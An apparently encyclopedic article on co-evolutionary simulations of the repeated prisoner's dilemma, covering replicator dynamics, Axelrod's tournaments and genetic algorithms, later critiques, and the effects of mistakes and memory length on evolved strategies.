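# Co-evolutionary simulations: how game rules and learning setups shape the behaviour of adaptive agents

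## What a co-evolutionary simulation is

A co-evolutionary simulation is a computer model of a population of agents that adapt to one another. The agents play a game against each other and collect scores. High-scoring agents then leave more copies of themselves in the next generation, or low-scoring agents change how they play, and the population plays again. Because the opponents have changed, a way of playing that did well before may now do badly. Ordinary evolutionary computing lacks this feedback. For example, an engineer evolving a bridge design can test every generation of designs against the same load.

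These simulations are based on evolutionary game theory, which Perc and Szolnoki (2009), in *Coevolutionary games*, trace to work by John Maynard Smith and George Price in 1973. Classical game theory deals with players who reason about each other, but the evolutionary version only needs players to have a strategy, which is a rule that gives a move for every situation in the game. Even a bacterium or a short computer program can have one. How common a strategy becomes depends on its payoffs, which depend on how common the other strategies are.

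Definitions of co-evolution vary. Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz (2024) define it as the simultaneous evolution of two or more species with coupled fitness, which suggests separate populations, such as predators and prey. Perc and Szolnoki reserve "coevolutionary" for models in which something besides the strategies also evolves, such as the network of contacts or the players' reputations, and they warn that researchers have applied the term to rather different processes. In the broad sense, the term also covers a single population whose strategies adapt to each other.

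### Search method and model

Researchers run co-evolutionary simulations to search for good solutions to a game or to model some other system (Ficici, Melnik and Pollack, 2005, *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*).

Engineers use co-evolutionary simulations to search for good solutions. Someone who wants a strong checkers program may have no formula that measures a program's strength, but can always have two programs play each other. The handbook chapter *Coevolutionary Principles* describes the whole family of algorithms this way. They have no explicit measure of quality, so they select candidates by the outcomes of their encounters with each other. In one recent variant, SAFE, Sipper, Moore and Urbanowicz evolve a population of candidate solutions alongside a population of candidate ways of scoring them. Some methods for training language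 models have the same form, with an attacker that writes harmful prompts and a defender that learns to withstand them, as *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes. In all these cases the goal is a good player at the end, so the search has failed if the population just keeps cycling through the same strategies.

Modellers use co-evolution to learn which conditions produce which behaviour, rather than to find a winner. They change one condition, such as the payoff for cheating or the number of neighbours, then run the simulation again and compare how the population behaves. Endless cycling can therefore be a valid finding. The cases below all use co-evolution in this way.

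A simulation built to search for strong players can use any copying procedure that finds them. In a model, though, the copying procedure is an assumption about how real animals, people or firms change, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong answer. Ficici and colleagues found that results can depend on details of selection that a modeller might not otherwise think critical.

### What every model has to specify

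A complete model needs a game with payoffs, a list of strategies agents may use, a rule for who meets whom, a procedure that turns scores into changes in the population, and a source of new strategies. A published description that omits any of these is missing part of the explanation.

The game in much of this literature is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, and the usual numbers are these:

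| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R = 3 (reward) | S = 0 (sucker's payoff) |
| **You defect** | T = 5 (temptation) | P = 1 (punishment) |

A player scores more by defecting whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Yet both players get 3 if they cooperate and only 1 if they both defect. Any numbers with T > R > P > S give the same dilemma. In the repeated game, the same pair plays many rounds and each player can react to earlier rounds. Modellers usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that a pair scores more by cooperating throughout than by taking turns exploiting each other.

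Repeating the game allows a very large number of strategies. The best known is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won both of the tournaments between submitted strategies that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran and described in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Other strategies, such as always-defect and always-cooperate, ignore the other player's moves.

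To keep the list manageable, many modellers limit how far back an agent can look. A memory-one strategy depends only on what both players did in the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities describe the strategy: the chance of cooperating after both cooperated, after I cooperated and you defected, after I defected and you cooperated, and after both defected. A separate rule sets the opening move. With the probabilities in that order, tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0) and always-defect is (0, 0, 0, 0). The strategy (1, 0, 0, 1), known as win-stay, lose-shift, repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1. Values between 0 and 1 allow for chance. For example, (1, 0.3, 1, 0.3) is a forgiving tit for tat that cooperates after a defection 30% of the time. Reactive strategies, a still smaller class, depend only on the other player's last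 move. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* (2016) justifies such limits on the grounds that people have difficulty remembering past interactions accurately.

The simplest assumption about who meets whom is that the population is well mixed, meaning any agent is equally likely to meet any other. In a structured population, agents meet only their neighbours on a grid or network, so a cooperator may live mostly among cooperators even when they are rare overall. Perc and Szolnoki stress that the same game can end very differently in the two settings.

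### From scores to the next population

An agent's fitness is the score, usually its average payoff, that determines how many copies of its strategy enter the next generation. The selection rule converts scores into numbers of copies. For example, it might copy strategies in proportion to their payoff, or keep only the top-scoring half.

For a very large, well-mixed population, copying in proportion to payoff leads to the replicator equation:

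$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is the share of the population that uses strategy $i$, $f_i$ is the average payoff of that strategy against the present mix of opponents, and $\bar f$ is the average payoff across the population. A strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The rate of change is also proportional to $x_i$, because a strategy with few users has few agents to make copies. A strategy with a share of zero therefore stays at zero, so a simulation needs another source of new strategies. This can be mutation (altering a copy at random), recombination (splicing two parents' strategies together), or agents that occasionally try something arbitrary.

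Many simulations replace births and deaths by imitation. One player is picked at random, together with a second player who serves as a possible role model, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-\beta\,(\pi_{\text{model}} - \pi_{\text{own}})\right]}$$

where the two $\pi$'s are the payoffs of the role model and of the player who may copy. The number $\beta$ is the selection strength: it sets how strongly a difference in payoff changes the chance of copying. With $\beta = 0$ payoffs are irrelevant and the player tosses a coin. If the role model earned one point more, the chance of copying is 52% at $\beta = 0.1$, 73% at $\beta = 1$ and over 99% at $\beta = 5$. The rule also lets players copy someone who did worse. At $\beta = 1$ a player adopts the strategy of someone one point poorer 27% of the time. Perc and Szolnoki, who write the rule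 with $K = 1/\beta$, attribute such steps to unpredictable variations in payoff or to errors in decision making. They also describe a rule with no chance in it at all, under which every player copies its most successful neighbour.

How strongly a given $\beta$ makes selection act depends on how payoffs are measured. If one modeller adds up payoffs over ten rounds and another averages them per round, the same $\beta$ makes selection ten times as strong in the first model.

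Suppose a very large, well-mixed population has two strategies, A and B, and every player's payoff is its average against the whole population. Under the imitation rule, the share $x$ of A then changes by $x(1-x)\tanh[\beta(f_A - f_B)/2]$ per encounter, which is positive exactly when A earns more than B. The same strategy grows under the replicator equation, but at a different speed.

Modellers also want to know where a population can come to rest, and the standard concept for this is the evolutionarily stable strategy: a strategy that, once common, no rare alternative can displace. Write $E(A,B)$ for the payoff of A against B. A strategy $S$ is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy $M$ on the list, one of two conditions holds:

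- $E(S,S) > E(M,S)$, so that $S$ does better against the common strategy than the newcomer does; or
- $E(S,S) = E(M,S)$ and $E(S,M) > E(M,M)$, so that the two tie against the common strategy, and $S$ does better when it meets the newcomer.

The words "on the list" carry some weight, as the example below will show.

### Tit for tat against always-defect

Suppose a very large, well-mixed population has only two strategies, tit for tat and always-defect, and each encounter lasts $n$ rounds. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get $3n$ each. Two defectors get $n$ each. When tit for tat meets always-defect, the defector gets 5 and tit for tat gets 0 in the first round, then both get 1 in each of the remaining $n - 1$ rounds. Their totals are $n + 4$ and $n - 1$, respectively.

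| Payoff to | against tit for tat | against always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | $3n$ | $n - 1$ |
| **Always-defect** | $n + 4$ | $n$ |

If $x$ is the share of tit for tat, the average payoffs are

$$f_{\text{TFT}} = 3n\,x + (n-1)(1-x), \qquad f_{\text{AllD}} = (n+4)\,x + n\,(1-x)$$

and the difference between them is $(2n-3)\,x - 1$. Tit for tat therefore earns more when

$$x > \frac{1}{2n-3}$$

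and the replicator equation becomes $dx/dt = x(1-x)\,[(2n-3)x - 1]$. Below the threshold tit for tat dies out. Above it, always-defect does.

With ten rounds, the threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. In the table, a tit-for-tat player scores one point less than a defector would when it meets a defector, and 16 points more (30 against 14) when it meets another tit-for-tat player, so it breaks even if one meeting in 17 is with its own kind. If 5% of the population starts with tit for tat, those players average 10.05 points against the defectors' 10.20, and their share shrinks. If 10% starts with it, they average 11.1 against 10.4, and tit for tat takes over.

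| Rounds per encounter | Share that tit for tat must exceed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% (impossible) |
| 3 | 33% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 6% |
| 50 | 1% |

Tit for tat cannot spread among defectors when encounters last only two rounds. A defector who meets tit for tat gets 5 + 1 = 6, the same as each of two cooperators earns, so even a handful of defectors among reciprocators does at least as well as the majority. In longer games, both strategies are evolutionarily stable against each other, since $3n > n + 4$ for any $n$ above 2 and $n > n - 1$ always, so the outcome depends on the starting population as well as the rules. A population with 10% tit for tat ends in universal defection if encounters last six rounds and in universal cooperation if they last seven. A modeller who ran only one of those two lengths, or only one starting mix, could report either that cooperation evolves or that it does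 not, depending on which they chose.

The result also depends on there being only two strategies. If always-cooperate is added, it earns $3n$ against tit for tat, exactly what tit for tat earns against itself. The two strategies also tie in the second condition, so tit for tat is no longer evolutionarily stable. Unconditional cooperators can then spread by random drift, and defectors can exploit them. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary cycles of cooperation and defection*, studied these three strategies in finite populations with mutation and observed oscillations among them. Tit for tat is also vulnerable when the number of rounds is fixed and known. In a ten-round game, an agent that plays tit for tat for nine rounds and defects in the tenth gets 32 points against tit for tat, while tit for tat gets 30 against itself. Modellers often avoid this problem by ending each game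 at random, so that $n$ is the average number of rounds.

The threshold holds for an infinitely large population, in which a single tit-for-tat player is always below it. In a finite population, chance also affects which strategy takes over. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues modelled this with $N$ agents in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. At each step, one agent reproduces, with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an agent picked at random. If payoffs had no effect, a single newcomer's strategy would take over with probability $1/N$, because every agent would have the same chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole later population. A neutral control follows the same logic, using a run with the same copying and mutation but no link between success and survival.

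Nowak and colleagues show that, when selection is weak and the population is large, a lone reciprocator among defectors beats the $1/N$ benchmark if the threshold is below one third, which with the payoffs above means more than three rounds. Small populations need longer games, at least seven rounds for four agents and eleven for three, because a player who helps a competitor in a tiny group falls behind. Very large populations are also unfavourable at a given selection strength, since selection has too much time to remove a rare strategy before luck can lift it over the threshold. Intermediate sizes are therefore best for starting cooperation. The benchmark is low, at 1% for 100 agents, but beating it means that a single mutant can replace always-defect more often than chance alone would allow, even though always-defect passes the classical test of stability. Nowak and colleagues therefore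 propose a stricter test for finite populations, in which selection must oppose both a newcomer's initial spread and its complete takeover.

### Breeding, imitation and individual learning

So far, strategies have spread by copying. Copying covers two different processes, and a third kind of adaptation doesn't involve copying.

In breeding, an agent keeps its strategy for life. The population changes because some agents have more offspring than others, and agents don't need to know anyone's score. This is the natural way to model inherited behaviour, and genetic algorithms also work this way.

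Imitation takes place within a lifetime and requires agents to see how others are doing. Whose scores they see can matter a great deal. Tit for tat never outscores its opponent. It ties with another tit-for-tat player and loses to a defector by five points, however long the game. If players compared scores only with the partner they had just played, and only for that match, defection would have the advantage at every length of game. The threshold of $1/(2n-3)$ applies when players compare averages over many partners.

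An individual learner changes its behaviour from its own experience, following a learning rule. The most common is reinforcement learning, or trial and error, in which actions that earned reward become more likely. A learner does not need anyone to copy, so two agents are enough for co-evolution, and it can arrive at behaviour that nobody in the population has shown before. It compares the rewards of its own actions with each other, rather than comparing its payoff with another player's as an imitator does. Against tit for tat, a learner that counts only the immediate reward will drift towards defection, because in every round defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. A learner that also counts later rewards can discover that if it defects now, the other player will defect in the next round. How far ahead the learner looks is therefore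 another condition of the model that can change the outcome, as the length of the game or the starting share can in a population that breeds.

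## Axelrod's evolving strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Robert Axelrod first compared strategies that people had written, without evolving them. In 1979 he asked game theorists for computer programs and played the 14 entries, plus one that moved at random, against each other and against copies of themselves, for 200 rounds per match. Tit for tat, submitted by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, came first with an average of 504 points (two players who always cooperate get 600 each). Axelrod circulated the results and called for new programs. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) describes the second tournament, whose 62 entrants could take those results into account. Tit for tat also won this tournament, in which matches averaged 151 rounds and players did not know when a match would end.

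Axelrod then treated the entries as a population and had them multiply according to their payoffs. Tit for tat became the most common strategy, but copying could not produce a strategy that nobody had submitted. In *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Axelrod (1987) removed that limit with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure that the computer scientist John Holland had modelled on breeding.

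### Strategies as strings of 70 genes

Every strategy in the 1987 study chooses its move based on the last three rounds. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories, and a string of 64 letters, C or D, gives a move for each. Six more letters stand for imaginary moves by the two players in the three rounds before the game starts, so that the strategy has a history to use in the first rounds. The 70 letters are the strategy's genes. They allow 2<sup>70</sup> strings, or about 10<sup>21</sup>, and can encode tit for tat.

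A run started with 20 random strings and lasted 50 generations. In each generation:

1. Every individual played games of 151 moves, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and its fitness was its average score.
2. An individual with an average score got one mating. One standard deviation above the average earned two matings, and one standard deviation below earned none.
3. The parents paired off at random, and each pair had two offspring. Crossover cut both parents' strings at the same point and swapped the ends. For example, if one parent is all C and the other all D, a cut after the third gene gives one child with three Cs and 67 Ds, and another with three Ds and 67 Cs.
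4. Mutation flipped a letter at random, about once for every two offspring.

### Eight fixed opponents

In the first experiment, the 20 individuals played eight programs from the second tournament rather than each other. Axelrod chose these eight because a strategy's scores against them predict its score against the whole field, accounting for 98% of the variance. The eight programs never changed, so the individuals evolved without co-evolving.

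Axelrod ran the simulation 40 times, starting from random strings. In most runs, the population came to resemble tit for tat, and its median member did about as well as tit for tat. The evolved strategies kept cooperating after three rounds of mutual cooperation, defected when the other player defected without provocation, and resumed cooperating once the other player did. After three rounds of mutual defection, they kept defecting. They made the same choice as tit for tat 95% of the time.

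In 11 of the 40 runs, the median member did substantially better than tit for tat, which Axelrod defined as scoring at least 450 points against tit for tat's 428. These strategies defected on the first move, and sometimes on the second, then used the opponent's reaction to decide how to continue. With most opponents they "apologised" and settled into cooperation, but they could exploit one of the eight. As a result, they cooperated somewhat less with two others, but still scored higher overall. None of the programs people had submitted to the tournament could do this.

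Only 11 runs found the better strategy because defecting on the first move to test an opponent helps only if the rest of the strategy can handle the reply. Suppose a strategy defects on the first move against tit for tat and otherwise plays tit for tat itself. The two then take turns defecting for the whole game, and over 151 moves the strategy scores 380 points instead of the 453 it would have got from steady cooperation. If it apologises by cooperating on the second and third moves, the retaliation stops and it scores 452. In a population that already reciprocates, a mutation for early defection is therefore very harmful until the genes for an apology are in place, and those genes have no use until a player defects early. Axelrod described reciprocity here as a local maximum, meaning a strategy that every small change makes worse even though a better one exists further away. He had not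 expected evolution to do much better than tit for tat, and he noticed that it could only because he repeated the run so many times.

Crossover may help by combining genes that arose in different parents. When Axelrod gave each offspring a single parent, 5 of 40 runs reached the higher level, compared with 11 of 40 with two parents. The difference is barely significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed test.

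Axelrod warned against calling the exploiting rules better than tit for tat. They did better against these eight opponents in fixed proportions, but he doubted that they would do well elsewhere. If the opponents' shares of the population also changed with their scores, the exploited program would become rare. The exploiters would then lose the extra points they gained from it, but would still score lower with the two programs they cooperated with less.

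### A population as its own environment

In the second experiment, Axelrod removed the eight programs and had each individual play the 19 others in its generation, so the opponents changed whenever the population did. In his ten runs, cooperation and average scores typically fell at first, then began to recover after about 10 to 20 generations and kept rising as reciprocity became established.

The fall occurs because the initial strategies are random strings, so an opponent's moves depend little on what the player did before. Against an opponent that cooperates half the time regardless, cooperating earns 1.5 points per round on average and defecting earns 3. Individuals with more Ds in their strings therefore have more offspring. As they spread, everyone's score drops, since two players who move at random average 2.25 points per round and two defectors get only 1. A strategy that returns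 cooperation gains little at this stage because it has hardly anyone to cooperate with.

Defection stops paying so well once there are few cooperators left to exploit. The threshold from the previous section, above which tit for tat earns more than always-defect, is only 1 in 299 for games of 151 rounds. In a simplified version of Axelrod's population, with 20 players who all use one of those two strategies, the average scores are as follows:

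| Tit-for-tat players out of 20 | Average score of tit for tat | Average score of always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 151 |
| 2 | 166 | 151 |
| 5 | 214 | 152 |
| 10 | 294 | 153 |

A lone reciprocator has no partner and does slightly worse than the defectors. Two reciprocators do better than the defectors, because each gets 453 points from their game together, while a defector gets 155 from a game with a reciprocator, only four more than from a game with another defector. The selection rule magnifies these differences, because matings depend on how many standard deviations a score is from the average. When nearly everyone has the same score, the standard deviation is tiny, so a lone reciprocator would get no matings for being one point behind, while each of a pair would be about three standard deviations above the average. Axelrod's bred populations were more varied than this, but the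 table suggests why recovery could not start until several individuals could reciprocate at once, and why it then continued.

Fifty generations are too few to show whether cooperation lasts. *Twenty Years on*, Hoffmann's (2000) review of two decades of follow-up work, describes a study by John Miller in which a similar genetic algorithm also produced reciprocal cooperation after a few generations. But when Hoffmann ran such an algorithm for thousands of generations, cooperation and defection alternated. This happened because unconditional cooperators spread by chance among the reciprocators and let defectors return, as in the three-strategy example of the previous section. In *The Genetic Algorithm, the Evolution of Cooperation, and "Niceness" in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Hourigan and Eck also found that cooperation evolved from a random start, but that a strategy of never defecting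 first was unstable unless selection actively favoured it.

### Testing the advice: nice, provocable, forgiving

Axelrod concluded from the tournaments that people in similar situations should be nice (never the first to defect), provocable (quick to retaliate) and forgiving (ready to cooperate again afterwards). The 29 runs that ended near tit for tat seem to support this advice. However, when the game theorist Ken Binmore reviewed *The Complexity of Cooperation*, where Axelrod reprinted the study, he accepted only the advice to retaliate, and only for two-player games.

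Binmore bases his objection to forgiveness on simulations by Bruce Linster. Linster started with all 26 finite automata that have at most two states, instead of programs that people happened to submit. A finite automaton is a simple machine that makes a fixed move in each of its states and changes state according to what the opponent does. From a wide variety of starting mixes, more than half the population ended up playing GRIM, which cooperates until the opponent defects once and then defects forever.

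One of the 26, which Binmore calls TAT-FOR-TIT, shows how GRIM can benefit from never forgiving. It plays win-stay, lose-shift but opens with defection, so it defects until the opponent does too, then cooperates until the opponent's next defection. Against tit for tat, it falls into a three-round cycle in which both players average 2 points per round. Against GRIM, it keeps switching back to cooperation while GRIM continues to defect, so GRIM averages 3 points per round and TAT-FOR-TIT averages half a point. GRIM therefore gains from refusing to forgive when the field contains such opponents, but would gain nothing from it among players who never defect first.

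In *Reconsideration of Axelrod's Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Shiomura (2014) also stresses GRIM's high average payoff in simulations based on the replicator equation, and suggests that rapid growth of an enforcer like GRIM can dampen the swings between full cooperation and full defection. But GRIM does not win in every simulation either, and only about 3% of behavioural traits in Miller's evolved populations were of this unforgiving kind. Because GRIM is also nice in Axelrod's sense, Linster's result is evidence against forgiveness but not against niceness.

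The case against niceness builds on the 11 exploiting runs. Binmore reports that Daniel Probst ran very large numbers of much longer simulations and found the reverse of what Axelrod expected. Reciprocators like tit for tat did well at first, but "mean machines", which begin by trying to exploit the opponent, prevailed in the end. Axelrod's argument that exploiters run out of victims works for always-defect, which earns only 1 point per round against its own kind, but not for TAT-FOR-TIT, because two copies of it defect once and then cooperate for the rest of the game. In a long game, both TAT-FOR-TIT and tit for tat average about 3 points per round with their own kind and 2 with each other, so whichever has more than about half the population takes over. A mean strategy can therefore exploit cooperators while they last and still be stable after they are gone. Whether it takes over depends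 on the starting mix, and Binmore criticises Axelrod for treating runs that start with enough tit for tat for it to win as evidence that other starting mixes do not matter.

### Rerunning the tournaments

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) used the scores from Axelrod's first tournament to test how much tit for tat's success depended on the tournament format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way, 756,756 in all, and sent the winner of each group to a final. Tit for tat won 11% of these contests, while the original runner-up won 30% and the program that had come sixth won 25%. In their games with tit for tat, both of these programs had scored 600 to its 595, the result of cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Axelrod still classed them as nice. Those five points usually decide a final among cooperative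 programs, but in the full tournament they mattered less than how each program fared against a few awkward opponents at the bottom of the table. The programs that Axelrod called nice won 99.7% of the two-stage contests, so the reanalysis weakens the case for tit for tat much more than the case for niceness. The result also depends on players knowing when the game will end, which the second tournament ruled out.

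In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the tournament's surviving Fortran code running again and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the repeats. Otto Borufsen's program, a more elaborate relative of tit for tat with extra rules for escaping mutual retaliation and spotting hostile or random opponents, won 31%. Tit for tat was therefore the most likely winner, but Borufsen's program could have won with different random numbers.

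The field was also unusually cooperative. Programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many entrants, knowing that tit for tat had won the first tournament, had designed theirs to cooperate with it. When Knight and colleagues added 209 strategies from a modern library, Borufsen's program ranked highest of the original entries, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it had been trained by computer against a fixed collection of more than 170 opponents, as described in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017). This training is a larger version of Axelrod's first experiment and has the same limitation, that the opponents do not adapt. In the 2017 paper's tournament of 176 strategies, tit for tat won none of the 50,000 repeats.

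Knight and colleagues keep the advice to reciprocate but make the rest conditional. They suggest that players should be nice when games are long or mistakes are rare, may be clever and a little envious of the opponent's score, and should adjust to how cooperative the others are. (The next section covers mistakes and longer memories.) Changing the payoffs can also change the winner, as Kretz found in *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Complete Memory-Size-Three Strategies* (2011) after entering a complete class of strategies with up to three moves of memory rather than a hand-picked field.

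### A framework for finding conditions

Hoffmann accepts that Axelrod's results are sensitive to his assumptions, but defends the work because Axelrod was looking for the conditions under which cooperation can emerge, the question that opens *The Evolution of Cooperation*. On this reading, a simulation in which cooperation fails is as useful as one in which it succeeds, provided one knows what changed between them. Hoffmann sorts the later studies by the assumption they altered, such as the starting population, the payoffs or how players are matched. Letting players refuse partners helps cooperation, while knockout contests hurt it because tit for tat never outscores its opponent. Penalising strategies for complexity favours always-defect, which is simpler than any strategy that reciprocates. Cooperation evolved in a wide range of these settings, usually through some form of conditional cooperation,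 though not necessarily tit for tat. In some settings defection evolved instead.

This is a good defence of the co-evolutionary experiment, whose main result is an account of how reciprocity can start among defectors. It is a less convincing defence of the advice in the chapter "How to Choose Effectively" of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, because a person who follows that advice needs to know what kind of opponents to expect. Binmore adds that even claims about conditions need far more testing than Axelrod gave them, and that theory should guide the testing by showing in advance where a population might settle. Axelrod's 1987 results come from 90 runs. When Binmore and two colleagues studied evolution in a simple bargaining game, they ran half a million simulations and found that rounding to ten decimal places was not accurate enough.

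## Mistakes, memory and the list of allowed strategies

Axelrod's evolving players always made the move their genes specified and remembered only the last three rounds. In *Evolutionary Phenomena in Simple Dynamics* (1991), by the physicist Kristian Lindgren, players sometimes make the wrong move, and mutation can lengthen their memory.

### Strategies that can grow

Lindgren counted memory in single moves instead of rounds. A player with memory 1 knows only the opponent's last move. Memory 2 adds the player's own last move, memory 3 adds the opponent's move before that, and so on. A strategy is a string of digits, one for each history the player can tell apart, with 1 for cooperate and 0 for defect. With memory 1, the first digit is the reply to a defection and the second is the reply to a cooperation. This gives four strategies: always-defect (00), tit for tat (01), always-cooperate (11)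 and a contrarian that does the opposite of the opponent's last move (10). Memory 4 takes sixteen digits and allows 65,536 strategies.

Mutation can flip one digit of a string, throw away half of the string, or write the whole string twice. Doubling turns tit for tat into 0101. The four digits are the replies after both players defected, after only the player itself did, after only the opponent did, and after neither did, so 0101 still copies the opponent. Doubling therefore doesn't change a strategy's score at first, but later mutations can turn the longer string into a strategy that two digits cannot express. For example, flipping the first two digits of 0101 gives 1001, which is win-stay, lose-shift.

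In each generation, every strategy plays every other, and high scorers take a larger share of a fixed-size population. Each move has a 1% chance of being the opposite of what the strategy specifies. Games are infinitely long. Because moves can go wrong, the long-run average score does not depend on how a game began, so Lindgren could calculate it exactly and needed no genes for opening moves.

The runs started with equal shares of the four memory-1 strategies. Lindgren observed long periods in which the mix of strategies hardly changed, separated by short upheavals in which a new mutant spread and many established strategies died out. Memories tended to get longer from one stable period to the next, and some runs reached a group of memory-4 strategies that mutants could not displace. In *Simple Dynamics with Rich Implications*, the economist W. Brian Arthur says a longer memory is an advantage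 because it helps a strategy better anticipate its opponent's moves. Many of the moves to be anticipated resulted from mistakes.

### What one mistake does

The table follows two pairs of players who cooperate until player A defects by mistake in round 2 (in bold).

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat, player A | C | **D** | C | D | C | D |
| Tit for tat, player B | C | C | D | C | D | C |
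| Win-stay, lose-shift, player A | C | **D** | D | C | C | C |
| Win-stay, lose-shift, player B | C | C | D | C | C | C |

In the tit-for-tat pair, B defects in round 3 in response to A's mistake, while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In round 4 the roles are reversed, and the two keep alternating until the next mistake. At a 1% error rate that takes about 50 rounds, during which each player averages 2.5 points instead of 3. The next mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or to start mutual defection, which lasts until a further mistake. Over a very long game each player averages 2.25 points, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin. Making mistakes rarer doesn't change this average, because the time the pair takes to leave each bad pattern grows in proportion to the time it takes to fall into one.

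In the other pair, A earns 5 from the mistake and repeats the defection, while B earns 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn only 1, so both switch back to cooperation. The pair loses five points in total because of the mistake.

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund drew attention to this repair in *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift* (1993), in which they evolved memory-one strategies with mistakes. They also identified another advantage, which is that a win-stay, lose-shift player that defects by mistake against an unconditional cooperator earns 5 and keeps defecting. Unconditional cooperators therefore can't spread by drift and make the population vulnerable to defectors, as they can among tit-for-tat players. But win-stay, lose-shift does badly against always-defect, because it tries cooperation again every second round. It usually can't spread until a stricter reciprocator has removed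 the defectors.

This weakness matters with the usual payoffs. Always-defect averages 3 points per round against win-stay, lose-shift, the same as the reward for mutual cooperation. With 1% mistakes, always-defect earns 2.99 against win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn 2.95 among themselves, so defectors can invade. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* shows that, in general, win-stay, lose-shift is evolutionarily stable if the benefit of cooperation is large enough relative to its cost and mistakes are rare enough. This holds only when both players move at the same time. If they take turns, stable cooperation requires players to randomise after mutual defection, and none of the cooperative memory-one strategies is evolutionarily stable.

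Lindgren's memory-4 strategies solve the problem by punishing for longer. After a single mistake, both players defect for two rounds and then resume cooperation together. A strategy that waits for two rounds of mutual defection before cooperating again can limit always-defect to a repeating sequence of 5, 1 and 1 points, an average of 2.33 per round. In a follow-up, Lindgren (1996) represented strategies as finite automata instead of strings, and a very robust error-correcting strategy evolved there too.

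Occasional mistakes can also stabilise cooperation, as *A simple model of cognitive processing in repeated games* describes for a different game. If nobody ever errs, players have no occasion to punish, so selection does not remove mutants that have lost the ability to punish until a defector arrives. With rare mistakes, such a mutant resumes cooperation while its partner is still punishing, and so receives a lower payoff. In that model, cooperative strategies did not emerge at high mistake rates.

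People seem to use both kinds of repair. Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play the repeated game either without interruption or with a memory task between rounds. Most uninterrupted players behaved roughly like win-stay, lose-shift. Those with the memory task tended towards a generous tit for tat, which sometimes cooperates after the other player defects and requires less memory.

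### Does a longer memory mean a useful one?

Memory may have grown in Lindgren's model for reasons other than adaptation to a difficult environment. Seth (1999), in *A Cybernetic Perspective on the Role of Noise*, tested the adaptation explanation on a related model with the same three kinds of mutation. Without noise, the average memory stayed at its starting value of one round or fell to zero. When 1% of moves were carried out wrongly, longer memories evolved in some of the ten runs. They evolved just as much when Seth left the moves alone and replaced 1% of payoffs with random ones, even though memory cannot help an agent counter random payoffs.

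Seth then let the strings grow but stopped players from using more than one round of memory. Memory still grew, although the extra memory could not affect play. In this version, noise seems to have kept the population moving among possible strings rather than giving longer ones an advantage.

A second version of the model, in which players could refuse partners and long strings carried a small penalty, produced a different result. Cooperation averaged 86% instead of 14%, and wrong moves now led to significantly longer memories than random payoffs did. Memory was probably useful here because there was steady cooperation for a mistake to disrupt. Lindgren's case for useful memory rests on more than growth in memory, since one can work out how his memory-4 strategies repair mistakes and limit defectors. But a run with unusable memory is an easy check on any claim of this kind.

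### Mutation, turnover and the end state

In Lindgren's model the chance of a wrong move is fixed. Iliopoulos, Hintze and Adami (2010), in *Critical Dynamics in the Evolution of Stochastic Strategies*, let selection shape how randomly players move. Each of their 1,024 players has five genes: the four probabilities of a memory-one strategy and one more for the first move against a new partner. All genes start at 0.5, and a mutation replaces one with a random number between 0 and 1.

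At every step, each player on a 32 × 32 grid plays one round with each of its eight neighbours. Then a fixed fraction of players, chosen at random, dies and is replaced by offspring of the survivors. Players with higher accumulated scores are more likely to reproduce. The parent must be a neighbour of the gap in the structured version but can come from anywhere on the grid in the well-mixed version. After 500,000 steps, Iliopoulos and colleagues picked a surviving player and traced its ancestors back to the start. They averaged the results of 80 such runs.

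With 1% of players dying per step and a mutation rate of 0.5% per gene, the structured population evolved towards a cooperative strategy. Its probability of cooperating was about 0.99 after both players had cooperated, 0.23 after only the opponent had defected, 0.32 after only the player itself had defected, and 0.45 after both had defected. It therefore usually retaliated, and it often defected again on an opponent it had just exploited. It did not closely match tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift, and no strategy with only zeros and ones as probabilities appeared among the ancestors.

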